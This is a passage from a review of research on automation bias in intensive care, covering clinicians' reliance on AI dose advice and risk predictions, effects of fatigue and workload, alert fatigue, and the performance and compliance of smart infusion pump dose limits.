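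Both experiments also cast doubt on clinicians' ratings as a measure of whether explanations help. In the 2023 experiment, doctors who rated the explanations as useful followed the explained advice no more closely than the other doctors did. In the 2024 experiment, the ratings were unrelated to how long doctors looked at each explanation.

### Taking part of the advice

The dose changes at Imperial suggest that clinicians do more with a recommendation than accept or refuse it. Two American studies observed this directly. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023) had 24 intensive care clinicians make treatment decisions on real sepsis cases with AI recommendations. Some clinicians ignored the advice and some trusted it, but they often followed one part, rejected another or delayed a step, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation. For example, a doctor might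 give the recommended fluid but wait an hour before starting the recommended vasopressor. Explanations generally raised the clinicians' confidence in the AI, though they may not have followed it more closely.

Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, looked more closely at how doctors make such decisions. They asked 25 intensive care fellows, who had finished their general training and were specialising, to think aloud over four complicated sepsis cases. Each fellow had AI help with three of the four. The help ranged from a risk score alone to a direct recommendation, and some displays showed how other doctors had treated similar patients.

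One patient, a man in his seventies, needed more and more oxygen, possibly because he had received too much fluid. Nineteen fellows saw a display that mentioned diuretics, drugs that make the kidneys remove fluid. Twelve of them considered giving one, and nine of those did. Of the six fellows with no AI, one considered it. One fellow said they would not necessarily have thought of diuretics without the display. With only six doctors in the comparison group, the difference could be due to chance, and nobody knows which decision was best for this patient. If the effect is real, software can influence treatment simply by listing an option, and doctors may give less thought to a treatment missing from the list, as happened with drugs without alerts in Lyell's experiment.

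In several cases, the AI's recommendation surprised the fellows, and they worked out a new justification for it and then followed it. They did think about the recommendation, so this does not fit the definition of automation bias neatly, but they started from the software's conclusion and looked for reasons that would make sense of it. If the conclusion were wrong, this reasoning would lead to a commission error while still sounding careful to a colleague.

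For another patient, by contrast, the software flagged a history of heart valve disease, although her latest heart scan showed none. Four of the five fellows who saw the flag spent extra time looking for other signs of heart trouble. They concluded that the old problem had resolved and that she could take more fluid, despite what the flag had seemed to imply. None of the six fellows without AI for this case gave her more than a litre. Flagging a puzzling fact may encourage more checking than making a recommendation does, because it leaves the conclusion to the doctor.

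Negotiation can protect patients. Many fellows who saw advice to add a second vasopressor preferred to give fluid first and see how the patient responded, which could reveal a mistake. But negotiation can also lead clinicians to follow part of a bad recommendation, and a hospital that logged only "accepted" or "rejected" would miss this. Neither study shows how often negotiation helps or harms. In the 2026 study, Sivaraman and colleagues did not try to measure whether the AI improved decisions.

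### Misleading predictions and a fall of "over 100%"

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes the Ohio State experiment, which was much larger and concerned risk predictions. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases to judge whether the patient was heading for an emergency. They worked under four conditions: with no AI, with a percentage prediction of the need for emergency care, with notes highlighting relevant data, and with both. In every condition they could see the patient's vital signs and laboratory results.

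In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for patients who went on to have an emergency and low concern for the rest. Compared with having no AI, participants performed 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

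The university's press release describes this second result as an "over 100% degradation" in decision-making. The percentage is a change relative to how the participants performed without AI, not the share of decisions that were wrong. Neither the release nor Morey's essay gives the formula, but two kinds of score could produce a figure above 100%.

"120% worse" could describe a score that can fall below zero, such as the gap between concern for emergencies and concern for other patients. Suppose people with no AI rate emergencies at 7 and other patients at 3, a gap of 4. A fall of 100% would close the gap, and they could no longer tell the two groups apart. A fall of 120% would reverse it to −0.8, and they would worry slightly more about the patients who were fine. The figure could also describe a score that counts error, such as the distance between each rating and the ideal one, which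 would mean that the average error had more than doubled.

The damage was severe on either reading, but the first seems more likely because Morey and colleagues write that misleading predictions led nurses to consistently mistake emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

The figures describe the extremes, though, and most predictions from a working system would fall between them. Morey and colleagues use the contrast to argue against judging such tools by average performance. For example, if nine predictions in ten had the best effect seen in the experiment and one had the worst, performance would improve by 60% nine times and fall by 108% once (taking the middle of each range), for an average gain of about 43%. A hospital looking at that average would be pleased with the tool, even though it had made the staff's judgement much worse for one patient in ten.

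Adding notes to the prediction made no significant difference. Even when the highlighted data contradicted the prediction, participants were influenced more by the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar on the screen. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said the bar "swept everything else away". Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) also reports that explanations did not consistently offset the effect of poor predictions. Morey and colleagues think the predictions changed how participants interpreted the patient's data, not that participants were lazy or deliberately left the decision to the AI. This resembles the "looking-but-not-seeing" effect.

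### Why the doctors caught errors that the students missed

The results conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Imperial's main measure was whether doctors would stop a dose, yes or no, while Ohio State used a rating that could move by a point or two. A doctor could pass the Imperial test and still shift their own dose towards the dangerous one, as many seem to have done. If Festor and colleagues had scored only the change in dose, their doctors would have looked more suggestible.

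The size of the error probably matters most. The Imperial researchers made the unsafe doses deliberately extreme to find a lower limit on how often doctors would follow dangerous advice. A large dose of a drug that raises blood pressure looks wrong at once when the pressure is already high. A predicted 20% chance of an emergency never looks absurd in that way, and doctors can discover that it is wrong only by reassessing the patient. Festor and colleagues compare their unsafe recommendations to the false outputs of language models, which also come without warning and are worded as confidently as true ones. The comparison is fair with respect to tone, but a language model's mistakes are often plausible, and doctors would probably stop fewer than 83% of plausible errors.

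Expertise is the most obvious difference between the two groups. Working intensive care doctors know what a normal noradrenaline dose is, whereas most of the Ohio State participants were undergraduates. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) provides weak evidence from other fields that experts are less affected by bad advice. Misleading AI cut accuracy from 51% to 34% among non-experts judging art, and from 51% to 44% among dermatology professionals. The tasks differed, however, so expertise may not explain the gap.

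Qualified clinicians are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), inaccurate predictions raised clinicians' false positives from 40% to 55% and their false negatives from 31% to 41%. Among doctors already working in intensive care, more experience seems to add little protection, since neither Imperial experiment found that it had a clear effect. The Ohio State study included too few licensed nurses to show much about them separately.

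The order of events also favoured the doctors. They examined the patient and committed to a dose before seeing the AI's advice, while the nursing participants saw the prediction alongside the patient's data. A doctor who has already chosen 0.10 can compare that dose with a recommendation of 0.50. Answering first can't fully protect against wrong advice, because Goddard's general practitioners also did so and still abandoned some correct answers, although the wrong advice they received was presumably less extreme.

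The doctors also had reasons to be suspicious. The researchers had told them that nobody had tested the AI on new patients, and a third of its recommendations were dangerous. A working system would fail far less often. If 10 recommendations in 1,000 were unsafe and doctors stopped doses at the rates in the experiment, they would catch about eight of the unsafe doses but also stop about 287 safe ones. Only about one stop in 35 would prevent a dangerous dose. Staff would probably not keep intervening at that rate for long, and they would then let more of the unsafe doses through too.

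Time per case is harder to compare because the published descriptions of the Ohio State experiment don't report it. At Imperial there was no time limit, and the 19 doctors in the eye-tracking study averaged 5.4 minutes per patient and had no one else to look after. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can't reproduce the competing priorities and time pressure of a real unit. The experiment also didn't test nurses, who usually titrate the drug and are therefore most likely to face a wrong dose recommendation during a shift.

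## How fatigue and workload change reliance

Clinicians in intensive care supervise machines through the night, often with other tasks waiting. Many writers on medical AI expect tired and busy people to rely on automation more, because checking takes effort and they have little to spare. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has usually been reliable, when they are doing several things at once and when they are at the end of a shift. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* also links complacency to overload, complexity and fatigue, and Goddard and colleagues list workload, task complexity and time pressure among the influences on automation bias.

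This is a sensible expectation, but few experiments have tested it, and the most direct test of fatigue found the opposite.

### Two predictions about tired people

Robert Hockey's compensatory control model (1997) suggests why tiredness might not increase reliance. Hockey argued that people under strain try harder to protect the goal they care about most and let less important goals slip. They may also switch to methods that need less thought. A nurse at 5 am might keep a patient's blood pressure in range as well as at noon, but write up the chart late and answer colleagues slowly. Someone who measured only blood pressure would conclude that tiredness had done no harm.

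Under the model, how fatigue changes reliance on automation depends on how people regard checking. A tired nurse would probably keep comparing the syringe label with the pump screen if they see it as part of keeping the patient safe, perhaps more carefully because they know they are tired, but would probably drop the check early if they see it as a chore.

Earlier research gave some support to both predictions. In a 1998 experiment by Hockey and colleagues, people who had missed a night's sleep gathered less information while supervising a simulated process. Other studies found that sleep loss made people less willing to take risks. Because the model is compatible with either result, neither is strong evidence for it.

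### The Berlin night-shift experiment

Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the 2010 review of complacency, and two colleagues at the Berlin Institute of Technology published a test of these predictions in 2011. In it, 32 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support plant that kept oxygen, pressure and carbon dioxide within limits. When a part such as a valve broke, an alarm came on. The student had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair. The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

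An automated aid gave a diagnosis for each fault. For half of the students, it also carried out the whole response once they confirmed it. To check a diagnosis, students had to click on tanks, flow meters and graphs, each of which then showed its reading for ten seconds. The researchers used these clicks to measure how much of the necessary evidence each student had looked at.

The students trained for four hours, passed a test and then did two sessions a week apart. One ran from 10 am to 2 pm and the other from 4 am to 8 am, when they had been awake for more than 20 hours. Half of the students did the day session first. The researchers warned them that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that they should check its diagnoses. Over the two sessions, the aid diagnosed 36 faults correctly before it got one wrong, late in the second session.

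| Measure | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |
| Share of necessary readings checked | 92% | 97% |
| Time before ordering a repair | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Sleepiness (1 = wide awake, 7 = nearly asleep) | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Average time in a simple reaction test | 293 milliseconds | 309 milliseconds |

The sleepy students made fewer commission errors. The small rise in average checking, from 92% to 97%, could explain this because the daytime average included a few people who had largely stopped checking. Among the 16 students who were given the wrong diagnosis by day, the seven who followed it had looked at 75.5% of the necessary readings while using the aid, compared with 94.9% for the nine who caught it. The seven also checked less as time went on. For the wrong diagnosis itself, they looked at 61.5% of the necessary readings,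 while the nine looked at all of them. At night, checking stayed high throughout. The extra three seconds are weaker evidence of care, because sleepy people tend to do everything more slowly.

A test of automation bias needs to compare performance with and without the aid, and the experiment also comes close to doing this. Without the aid, students misdiagnosed about 4% to 8% of faults, with no clear difference between day and night. The daytime error rate of 44% with the aid was far higher than without it, while the night rate of 6% was about the same.

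The extra care had drawbacks. At night, students rated their effort higher and responded to the icon more slowly, as Hockey's model predicts. When the aid was removed for the last part of the session, students who had used the more automated version took longer to identify faults at night than by day, while those who had received only diagnoses did not show this difference. The statistical evidence for this contrast was borderline, but it concerns the most important moment in using a closed-loop system, when the system fails. If a controller titrates noradrenaline all night and then fails at 5 am, a clinician who is both tired and out of practice has to take over the infusion. In the Berlin experiment, students found faults as fast at night as by day while the more automated aid was working, so a hospital that measured only routine performance would have missed the problem.

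### How much weight the result can bear

The finding that tired people were less biased is based on only eight errors, seven during the day and one at night. Fisher's exact test gives about a 4% chance of a split at least this uneven if time of day made no difference. With one more error at night, that chance would be 11%. The true error rate at night could be anywhere from under 1% to about 30%.

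Participants' stable checking habits could have skewed the result. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, 11 of the 120 students never opened the drug reference and 34 opened it in every scenario. With groups of 16, a few more habitual non-checkers in one group would greatly affect the comparison. The order of sessions also differed between groups. Everyone who faced the wrong diagnosis by day had first used the aid at night, which may have affected what they expected of it.

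A more serious problem with applying the result to intensive care is that the Berlin students had little to do. They dealt with six faults in 40 minutes and could find the evidence they needed in a few clicks. Manzey and his colleagues suggested that checking may have helped the students stay awake. If so, checking might increase only when people have time for it. A nurse with two unstable patients does not need an extra task to stay alert. If a tired nurse must also walk to another bed, find a cuff and wake a patient to take a reading, the effort that the students put into checking may go into other tasks instead.

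### More checking without fewer errors

In *Circadian Effects on Simple Components of Complex Task Performance*, a later study funded by NASA, Clegg, Wickens and colleagues tried to separate the effects of the body clock from those of lack of sleep. The 49 participants worked on the same simulated plant at either 5 am or 5 pm, and none had to stay up all night. The aid diagnosed the first faults correctly, then gave a wrong diagnosis with wrong instructions, and was unavailable for the last fault.

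People tested at 5 am again checked more. They inspected the oxygen and nitrogen levels more often before the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and took more steps to confirm that diagnosis than they had for a correct one. The afternoon group did not increase its checking. But the extra checking did not make repairs more accurate, and accuracy did not differ significantly between morning and afternoon. On average, only 17% of the repairs participants ordered were right when the aid was wrong, compared with 89% when it was right and 66% when it was unavailable. Clegg and colleagues write that closer monitoring helped the early group diagnose the failure, but their accuracy figures do not support that.

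Training may explain why the Berlin students did so much better. They trained for four hours and had to pass a test, whereas Clegg's participants had about 40 minutes of training and a short practice. Someone who doesn't know which reading would contradict a diagnosis can look at all of them and still accept the diagnosis when it is wrong. Similarly, a new nurse could check a pump against the chart and miss an error because they don't know that the concentration on the label matters.

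The participants also did a separate test with four jobs at once, which included steering a target and watching for warning lights. They did most of it as well at 5 am as at 5 pm, but they noticed a red light 64% of the time at 5 am and 85% at 5 pm. The decline appeared only when the steering was difficult. People in earlier research had rated the monitoring job as boring and unimportant, and Hockey's model predicts that tired people will sacrifice this kind of task. The result suggests that fatigue and workload may do most harm together, and that people may then miss signals they aren't making an effort to watch.

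### Hard checks and low effort

Fatigue is a state of the person, while workload is what the job demands of them, so a nurse can be exhausted even on a quiet night. Workload includes the number of tasks, their difficulty and the time available, which can vary independently.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed 40 studies, six of them in health care, and found automation bias in people doing a single task as well as in people doing several at once. Researchers outside medicine had mostly believed that it arises only when people do several tasks at once. Lyell and Coiera also rated how hard it was in each study to check the automation's output, which they call verification complexity. The single tasks in which bias appeared usually involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the output was hard to check. The evidence was incomplete, because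 few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

A quiet shift in intensive care does not fully protect against automation bias. Comparing a syringe label with a pump screen takes seconds, but checking a recommended rate of noradrenaline means reassessing the patient. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that automation bias could affect a nurse's response to the recommendation even if the nurse had nothing else to do.

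They proposed that the underlying factor was cognitive load, the mental effort a task takes. Lyell's group later tested this with the medical students from the prescribing experiment and found that those who missed the unsafe drug had put in less effort, not more. The group reported no such difference for students who obeyed a false alert. Longer prescription lists increased cognitive load, but they had not increased the bias in the group's main experiment.

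These findings conflict less than they seem to, because people may put little effort into a demanding task. If checking is hard, some people will skip it and then find the task easy. That would produce both bias on demanding tasks and low cognitive load among the people who made errors. The low load might then be a result of trusting the software rather than a reason for it. To find out, researchers would have to measure people's load before they decide whether to check. Hospitals that ask staff whether they feel overloaded may miss those who have stopped checking.

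The students' reading times show that a longer task can reduce verification. In scenarios where they opened the drug reference, they spent 33.6% of their time reading it when they had three medicines to prescribe and 19.5% when they had eight. The share fell partly because entering five more prescriptions takes time. Multiplying these percentages by the median task times gives about 55 seconds of reading for three medicines and 63 seconds for eight, or roughly 18 and 8 seconds per medicine. The students seem to have spent about a minute checking regardless of the number of medicines, although they had no time limit.

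### Busy clinicians and repeated alerts

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, looked for effects of workload in everyday practice by analysing three and a half years of records from 112 primary care doctors and nurse practitioners in and around New York. The clinicians' software showed them nearly 1.3 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

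Clinicians were less likely to accept reminders when they received more of them per visit and when more of them were repeats. Clinicians who saw more patients in a year were no less likely to accept them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% relative fall in acceptance, so a clinician who accepted 20% of reminders at three per visit would be expected to accept 14% at four. Acceptance also fell by a tenth for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The effects on drug warnings were harder to measure, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them.

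Ancker and colleagues considered two explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians might be overloaded, with too much to sort through, or they might become desensitised, responding less to any alert over time. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not steadily decline, which counts against desensitisation. The evidence for overload was not entirely consistent either, since clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, which the researchers had not expected.

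This study is sometimes a poor fit for arguments about busy wards because it measured workload by the year. A part-time doctor with a very busy clinic every Monday would count as having a light workload, so the absence of an effect is weak evidence about what happens during an hour of heavy work. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, however, named time pressure and information overload as causes of alert fatigue. One dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record because they had opened it for another reason.

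Ancker and colleagues also did not judge whether each reminder was right, so the lower acceptance could reflect either carelessness or good judgment. The study shows that clinicians can rely less on alerts when they receive more of them, but not whether the same clinicians also became more likely to take the absence of an alert as a sign that nothing was wrong.

### Ten seconds to decide

Experiments can create time pressure more easily than they can recreate a busy shift. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, a countdown gave them ten seconds per image for half of the images. The estimates came from a real AI, which was accurate on about half of the images and noticeably wrong on the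 rest.

Rosbach's team counted it as automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing, and the expert then followed the AI to the wrong side. This happened in 19 of 280 assessments (about 7%) both with and without the countdown, so time pressure did not make it more common.

Experts gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. On a scale from 0 to 1, similar to the influence score in the Imperial study, the average weight rose from 0.48 to 0.54. When experts followed the AI across the threshold, their estimates were off by 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, even if not more frequent. But each group had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so the difference in error size could easily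 be due to chance.

Relying more on the AI may also have been reasonable. When the experts worked alone, the countdown increased their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. With the AI, their average error rose from 11.7 to 12.2 points, so the advice helped at least as much when they were rushed. Someone whose judgement has become less reliable should give more weight to a second opinion, if that opinion is good. Although the AI reduced average error, more of the estimates that followed it across the 25% threshold became wrong (38) than became right (29).

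The 7% figure has the same two weaknesses as the switching rate in Goddard's experiment with general practitioners. It includes assessments in which wrong advice could not have overturned a right answer. Also, no group repeated the task unaided, and estimates made by eye vary enough that some experts would have crossed the threshold even without advice.

Other research on time pressure has produced conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people relied on automation more when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. They also acknowledge that a countdown is a poor substitute for the time pressure of clinical work. In a hospital, time runs short because other cases are waiting, and a clinician can choose which to hurry.

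### What tired doctors describe

Intensive care doctors report making decisions differently late in a shift. Schiessl, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 doctors from three surgical units at a German university hospital for *Intensive care physicians' experiences of decision fatigue*. Decision fatigue, the idea that people's decisions change as they make more of them, remains disputed. Schiessl's team cite a review of 82 studies of health professionals in which only 45% of the studies that measured decision fatigue found a significant association with medical decisions.

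The doctors often found a stream of small decisions more draining than a few large ones. When tired, they described rereading text without taking it in, making prescribing mistakes and leaving decisions to the next shift. Some relied more on recent habit. The doctors thought fatigue affected emergency care least, because they could follow well-rehearsed routines, and that grave decisions such as withdrawing life support were protected because a team made them over several days. Decisions that seemed minor or could wait were the most vulnerable to fatigue.

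Several of these habits are relevant to automation, although the interviews did not ask about automated advice. Some doctors put off going to the bedside if they could get the information from the electronic chart, relying on the record instead of looking at the patient independently. This is particularly risky if the software's recommendation comes from the same record, because a faulty pressure reading would then affect both, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

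The doctors also preferred whichever option created less work, which suggests that fatigue could either increase or decrease reliance. A tired doctor may accept software's recommendation to leave a noradrenaline infusion alone, but find reasons to delay when it recommends a new central line, which takes time and concentration to insert. An interface that lets doctors accept a dose with one click but requires a written explanation for a rejection would encourage acceptance, while one that requires several steps to carry out a recommendation would encourage doctors to ignore it. Nobody has tested this in intensive care, and the interviews are only suggestive. They came from one department, and Schiessl and colleagues could not separate the effect of making many decisions from ordinary tiredness. Exhausted people may also misjudge how well they are working.

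Advice can add to clinicians' workload. In *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, Monzani, Barra and colleagues (2026) asked 12 specialists in childhood diabetes to manage a simulated case of diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Each specialist led a team and could consult a GPT-4-based chatbot with current treatment guidelines built in. The chatbot only gave advice, although the paper's subtitle describes AI as not ready to lead such treatment.

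The specialists rated the chatbot as novel (1.4 on a scale from −3 to 3) but inefficient (−1.2) and undependable (−1.1). In interviews afterwards, they said they had to enter precise data, pick out the useful parts of long answers and check the results, just when they were busiest. Monzani and colleagues conclude that the chatbot increased cognitive load. However, they describe no comparison team working without it, and the specialists had helped with national guidelines on the condition, so they were among the people with least to gain from advice.

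The specialists found the chatbot tiring partly because they verified what it told them. Accepting every answer would have been much less work. If such a tool saves time only when staff stop checking its answers, the saving comes from automation bias. A hospital that cut staffing because of that saving would leave clinicians less time for checking than they had before.

### The experiment nobody has done

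No published study seems to have tested whether fatigued intensive care nurses or doctors are more or less likely than rested ones to catch deliberately wrong automated advice. The Berlin experiment combined wrong advice with sleep loss, but its participants were engineering students. The doctors at Imperial College London saw dangerous recommendations but were not tested at the end of a night shift. Schiessl's doctors described real fatigue, but the study did not measure how they respond to a machine.

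A proper test would need four conditions, because fatigue can cause errors with no help from software. Researchers would compare rested and fatigued clinicians, with wrong advice and with none, on the same cases:

change in bias = (errors with wrong advice − errors with no advice, when fatigued) − (errors with wrong advice − errors with no advice, when rested)

Suppose that rested staff choose a wrong dose in 10% of cases without advice and 40% with wrong advice, while fatigued staff do so in 25% and 50%. Fatigue increases errors in both conditions, but the bias, measured as the increase in errors caused by wrong advice, falls from 30 percentage points to 25. A study that included only clinicians given wrong advice would report that fatigue had increased the bias.

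No such study exists, perhaps because it would need so many clinicians. Even a simpler study of whether fatigue raises errors with wrong advice from 20% to 30% would need about 290 clinicians in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if each saw one wrong recommendation. Imperial recruited 38 doctors. Testing the same people both rested and tired, with several wrong recommendations each, would reduce the number needed, but each error they noticed would make them warier of later recommendations.

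## Smart infusion pumps in working units

Researchers have studied smart pumps at the bedside for more than twenty years, so the evidence does not depend on simulations. It shows that staff can defeat a pump's dose check in two ways. They can bypass it (disuse), or they can leave it on but select the wrong drug, concentration or weight and take the lack of a warning as reassurance (an omission error). Pumps log bypasses, so hospitals can count them easily. Wrong selections are much harder to count, although they seem to be at least as common in some units.

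### How the pump checks a dose

Waterson, Al-Jaber and colleagues (2020), in *Twelve-Month Review of Infusion Pump Near-Miss Medication and Dose Selection Errors*, describe the programming of pumps at a large hospital in Riyadh. The steps are roughly these:

1. The nurse chooses between the drug library and "basic infusion", a mode with no drug name and no dose limits.
2. In the library, the nurse picks the drug from an alphabetical list and, if it has several uses, the use. Midazolam, a sedative, has separate entries for ventilated patients and for prolonged seizures.
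3. The pump displays the concentration and the nurse confirms it.
4. The nurse enters the dose and, for many drugs, the patient's weight.
5. The pump compares the dose with the limits for that entry, and the nurse confirms the settings and starts the infusion.

The limits also depend on the profile, the part of the library written for one type of unit. UConn Health's *BD Alaris Guardrails Editor* (2023) is a printout of an American hospital's library. Its adult critical care profile has columns for a soft minimum, a soft maximum and a hard maximum, but none for a hard minimum, so staff can apparently override any warning that a dose is too low.

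A nurse who reaches a hard limit must either change the dose or leave the dose-checking software, as Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*. The nurse can therefore still give the blocked dose by starting again in basic mode.

### Which errors the limits catch

*Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* (Kuitunen, Kärkkäinen and colleagues, 2022) describes how a neonatal intensive care unit in Helsinki tested dose limits for its infusion pumps before putting the limits into use. Two researchers programmed pumps with correct doses and deliberate overdoses for two imaginary babies. They had set each soft maximum 10% above the highest usual dose. None of the 32 correct doses triggered a warning, and all 32 tenfold overdoses did. Across twofold, fivefold and tenfold overdoses, the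 pumps caught 70 of 96 errors (73%).

The pumps missed some of the smaller errors because the limit is the same for every patient, whatever dose the doctor ordered:

smallest overdose that triggers a warning = upper limit ÷ intended dose

The unit's limit for noradrenaline was 0.55 micrograms/kg/minute. If a baby needs 0.4, the pump warns once the dose is about 1.4 times what the baby needs, but if a baby needs 0.1, the dose can be more than five times that amount before the pump warns. The check is therefore weakest for patients on low doses, but a lower limit would produce false warnings for the sickest patients.

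The pumps did much worse when the researchers entered one drug's rate on the pump delivering another. Only 24 of 98 such mix-ups (24%) triggered a warning, because a normal rate for one drug is often acceptable for another.

Dose limits do not protect against a wrong drug given at a plausible dose. If a nurse mistakes a syringe of adrenaline for noradrenaline and programs an ordinary noradrenaline dose, the pump gives no warning. The pump also gives no warning if the nurse enters 90 kg for a patient who weighs 70 kg and programs 0.1 micrograms/kg/minute, although the patient then receives about 0.13 micrograms/kg/minute.

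### A trial with the checks on and off

Most pump studies have no comparison group. The main exception is *A controlled trial of smart infusion pumps* (2005), in which Rothschild and colleagues followed 744 admissions for cardiac surgery. They alternated periods with the pumps' decision support on and off, and counted serious medication errors, meaning those that harmed a patient or could have.

Staff made 2.03 serious errors per 100 patient-pump-days with the support off and 2.41 with it on. The difference was not statistically significant, so the trial showed neither harm nor benefit from the software. Staff bypassed the library for about a quarter of infusions while the support was on, and Rothschild and colleagues thought this poor compliance partly explained the result.

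Bypassing the library is probably not the whole explanation, because three-quarters of infusions went through it. Waterson and colleagues cite an estimate that dose limits alone can avert 28% of intravenous medication errors, even in a hospital that manages its library closely. If that estimate held for the serious errors in this trial, and errors were equally common with and without the library, 75% compliance should have cut the rate by about 21%, from 2.03 to 1.60. If the rate had truly fallen that much, an observed rise to 2.41 would be unlikely. Either the errors were concentrated in the infusions that bypassed the library, or the limits caught fewer serious errors than the estimate suggests.

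The software might also have made nurses less careful, which would offset some of its benefit. The trial's error rates are compatible with this, but the difference could be due to chance. A simulation that Waterson and colleagues describe suggests otherwise. Nurses had to notice that a mannequin's wristband did not match the order, a mistake that dose limits cannot detect. They corrected the mistake 46% of the time with a traditional pump, 58% with a smart pump, and 88% with a pump that required them to scan the wristband. If smart pumps had made nurses complacent about the patient's identity, the rate with a smart pump should have been lower than with a traditional one.

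### How often staff use the library

Hospitals usually judge their smart pumps by compliance, the share of infusions that staff program through the library. It varies widely:

| Setting | Infusions counted | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac surgery trial, checks on | Not given here | About 75% |
| Adult heart and chest unit, Berlin, 2008–2009 | 133,601 | 92.8% |
| Children's unit, Madrid, 2010–2011 | Not given here | 78% |
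| Children's unit, Ireland, 2017 | 983 | 98.9% |
| Whole hospital, Riyadh, 12 months | 1,414,191 | 74.3% |
| Five adult units, Bogotá, 2023 | 35,738 | 66.1% |
| 90 institutions, 2014–2020 | 13,749,759 | 96.1% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable. The Irish researchers left out infusions that the library did not cover, such as some antibiotics. Counting them as bypasses would lower their figure from 98.9% to 95%. The figures for Riyadh and the 90 institutions include wards outside intensive care.

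Low compliance may have causes other than carelessness among nurses. *Intravenous Smart Pump Drug Library Compliance* (2018) found that compliance across 44 American hospitals varied with the type of pump and was higher where the library had more profiles. A nurse who can't find a suitable entry in an emergency may have good reason to use basic mode. But the limits then no longer protect the patient, and the log doesn't record the name of the drug.

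High compliance doesn't show that the checks are working well. Souza and colleagues, who work for the pump maker Baxter, compared institutions above and below 95% compliance, a common target. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often staff overrode warnings or changed a setting after one. In both groups, staff overrode more than 96% of the warnings they could override.

### What an intercepted error is

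Pump studies often report the number of errors that the software intercepted. *Impact of implementing smart infusion pumps in a pediatric intensive care unit* (2013) reported 92 in the Madrid unit over 17 months. Pharmacists and doctors judged that 49% could have had moderate, serious or catastrophic consequences. About 97% were doses or rates above a hard limit, the kind of gross error that limits catch best. The count gives little information about smaller errors or wrong drugs.

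Smart pumps can block doses that clinicians intended, as well as errors. In *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, Narváez-Martínez, Rosas-Santana and colleagues (2026) report 5,589 hard-limit blocks in Bogotá during the drug library's first year. The hard maximum for noradrenaline was 0.8 micrograms/kg/minute, and staff tried to program doses from 0.9 to 280. The dose of 280 must have been a slip, but a doctor may have intended 0.9 for a patient in severe shock.

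The Bogotá pumps blocked midazolam 735 times, although staff gave only 591 midazolam infusions through the library. Some nurses must have hit the limit repeatedly during the same infusion, either because they kept retrying or because the limit of 15 mg an hour was too low for some patients. Counting every block as a prevented error would greatly exaggerate the benefit.

The paper's summary also attributes 76% of the 5,589 blocks to noradrenaline, midazolam and fentanyl. Those three drugs account for only 25% of the total, or 1,381 blocks. The 76% is their share of the 1,814 blocks for high-alert drugs (those most likely to cause serious harm if misused). Narváez-Martínez and colleagues later describe the 76% as the share of potential adverse events prevented, which they cannot determine from their data.

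### The claim of errors in 60% of 133,601 infusions

*Medical device errors in intensive care units and patient safety* (Ziaudeen, Jesiah and Dakshinamoorthi, 2026) states that errors occurred in 60% of infusion starts (80,209 of 133,601). This much more alarming figure combines two unrelated studies.

The review's 60% figure comes from *The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps*. Observers at ten American hospitals compared 1,164 infusions with doctors' orders and hospital policy, and found at least one error in 699 of them. Many of the errors were missing labels or other breaches of policy. Of the remaining errors, 492 reached a patient without causing harm, four required extra monitoring or treatment to prevent harm, and one caused temporary harm. The study was not specific to intensive care.

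The figure of 133,601 comes from the Berlin pump logs. Elsewhere in their review, Ziaudeen and colleagues correctly describe those logs as 20 months of records from one intensive care unit. The Berlin researchers did not compare the infusions with orders, so the 60% error rate could not have come from the logs. The number 80,209 does not appear in the published summaries of either study, and its origin is unclear.

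The Berlin researchers recorded how staff programmed the pumps and what happened when a dose exceeded a limit. The pumps warned of a potentially harmful overdose 717 times, or about once in 186 starts. Staff reprogrammed the pump after 66 of those warnings, or about once in 2,000 starts. Warnings were more frequent in the early morning, perhaps because staff were tired or because of the work they do at that hour.

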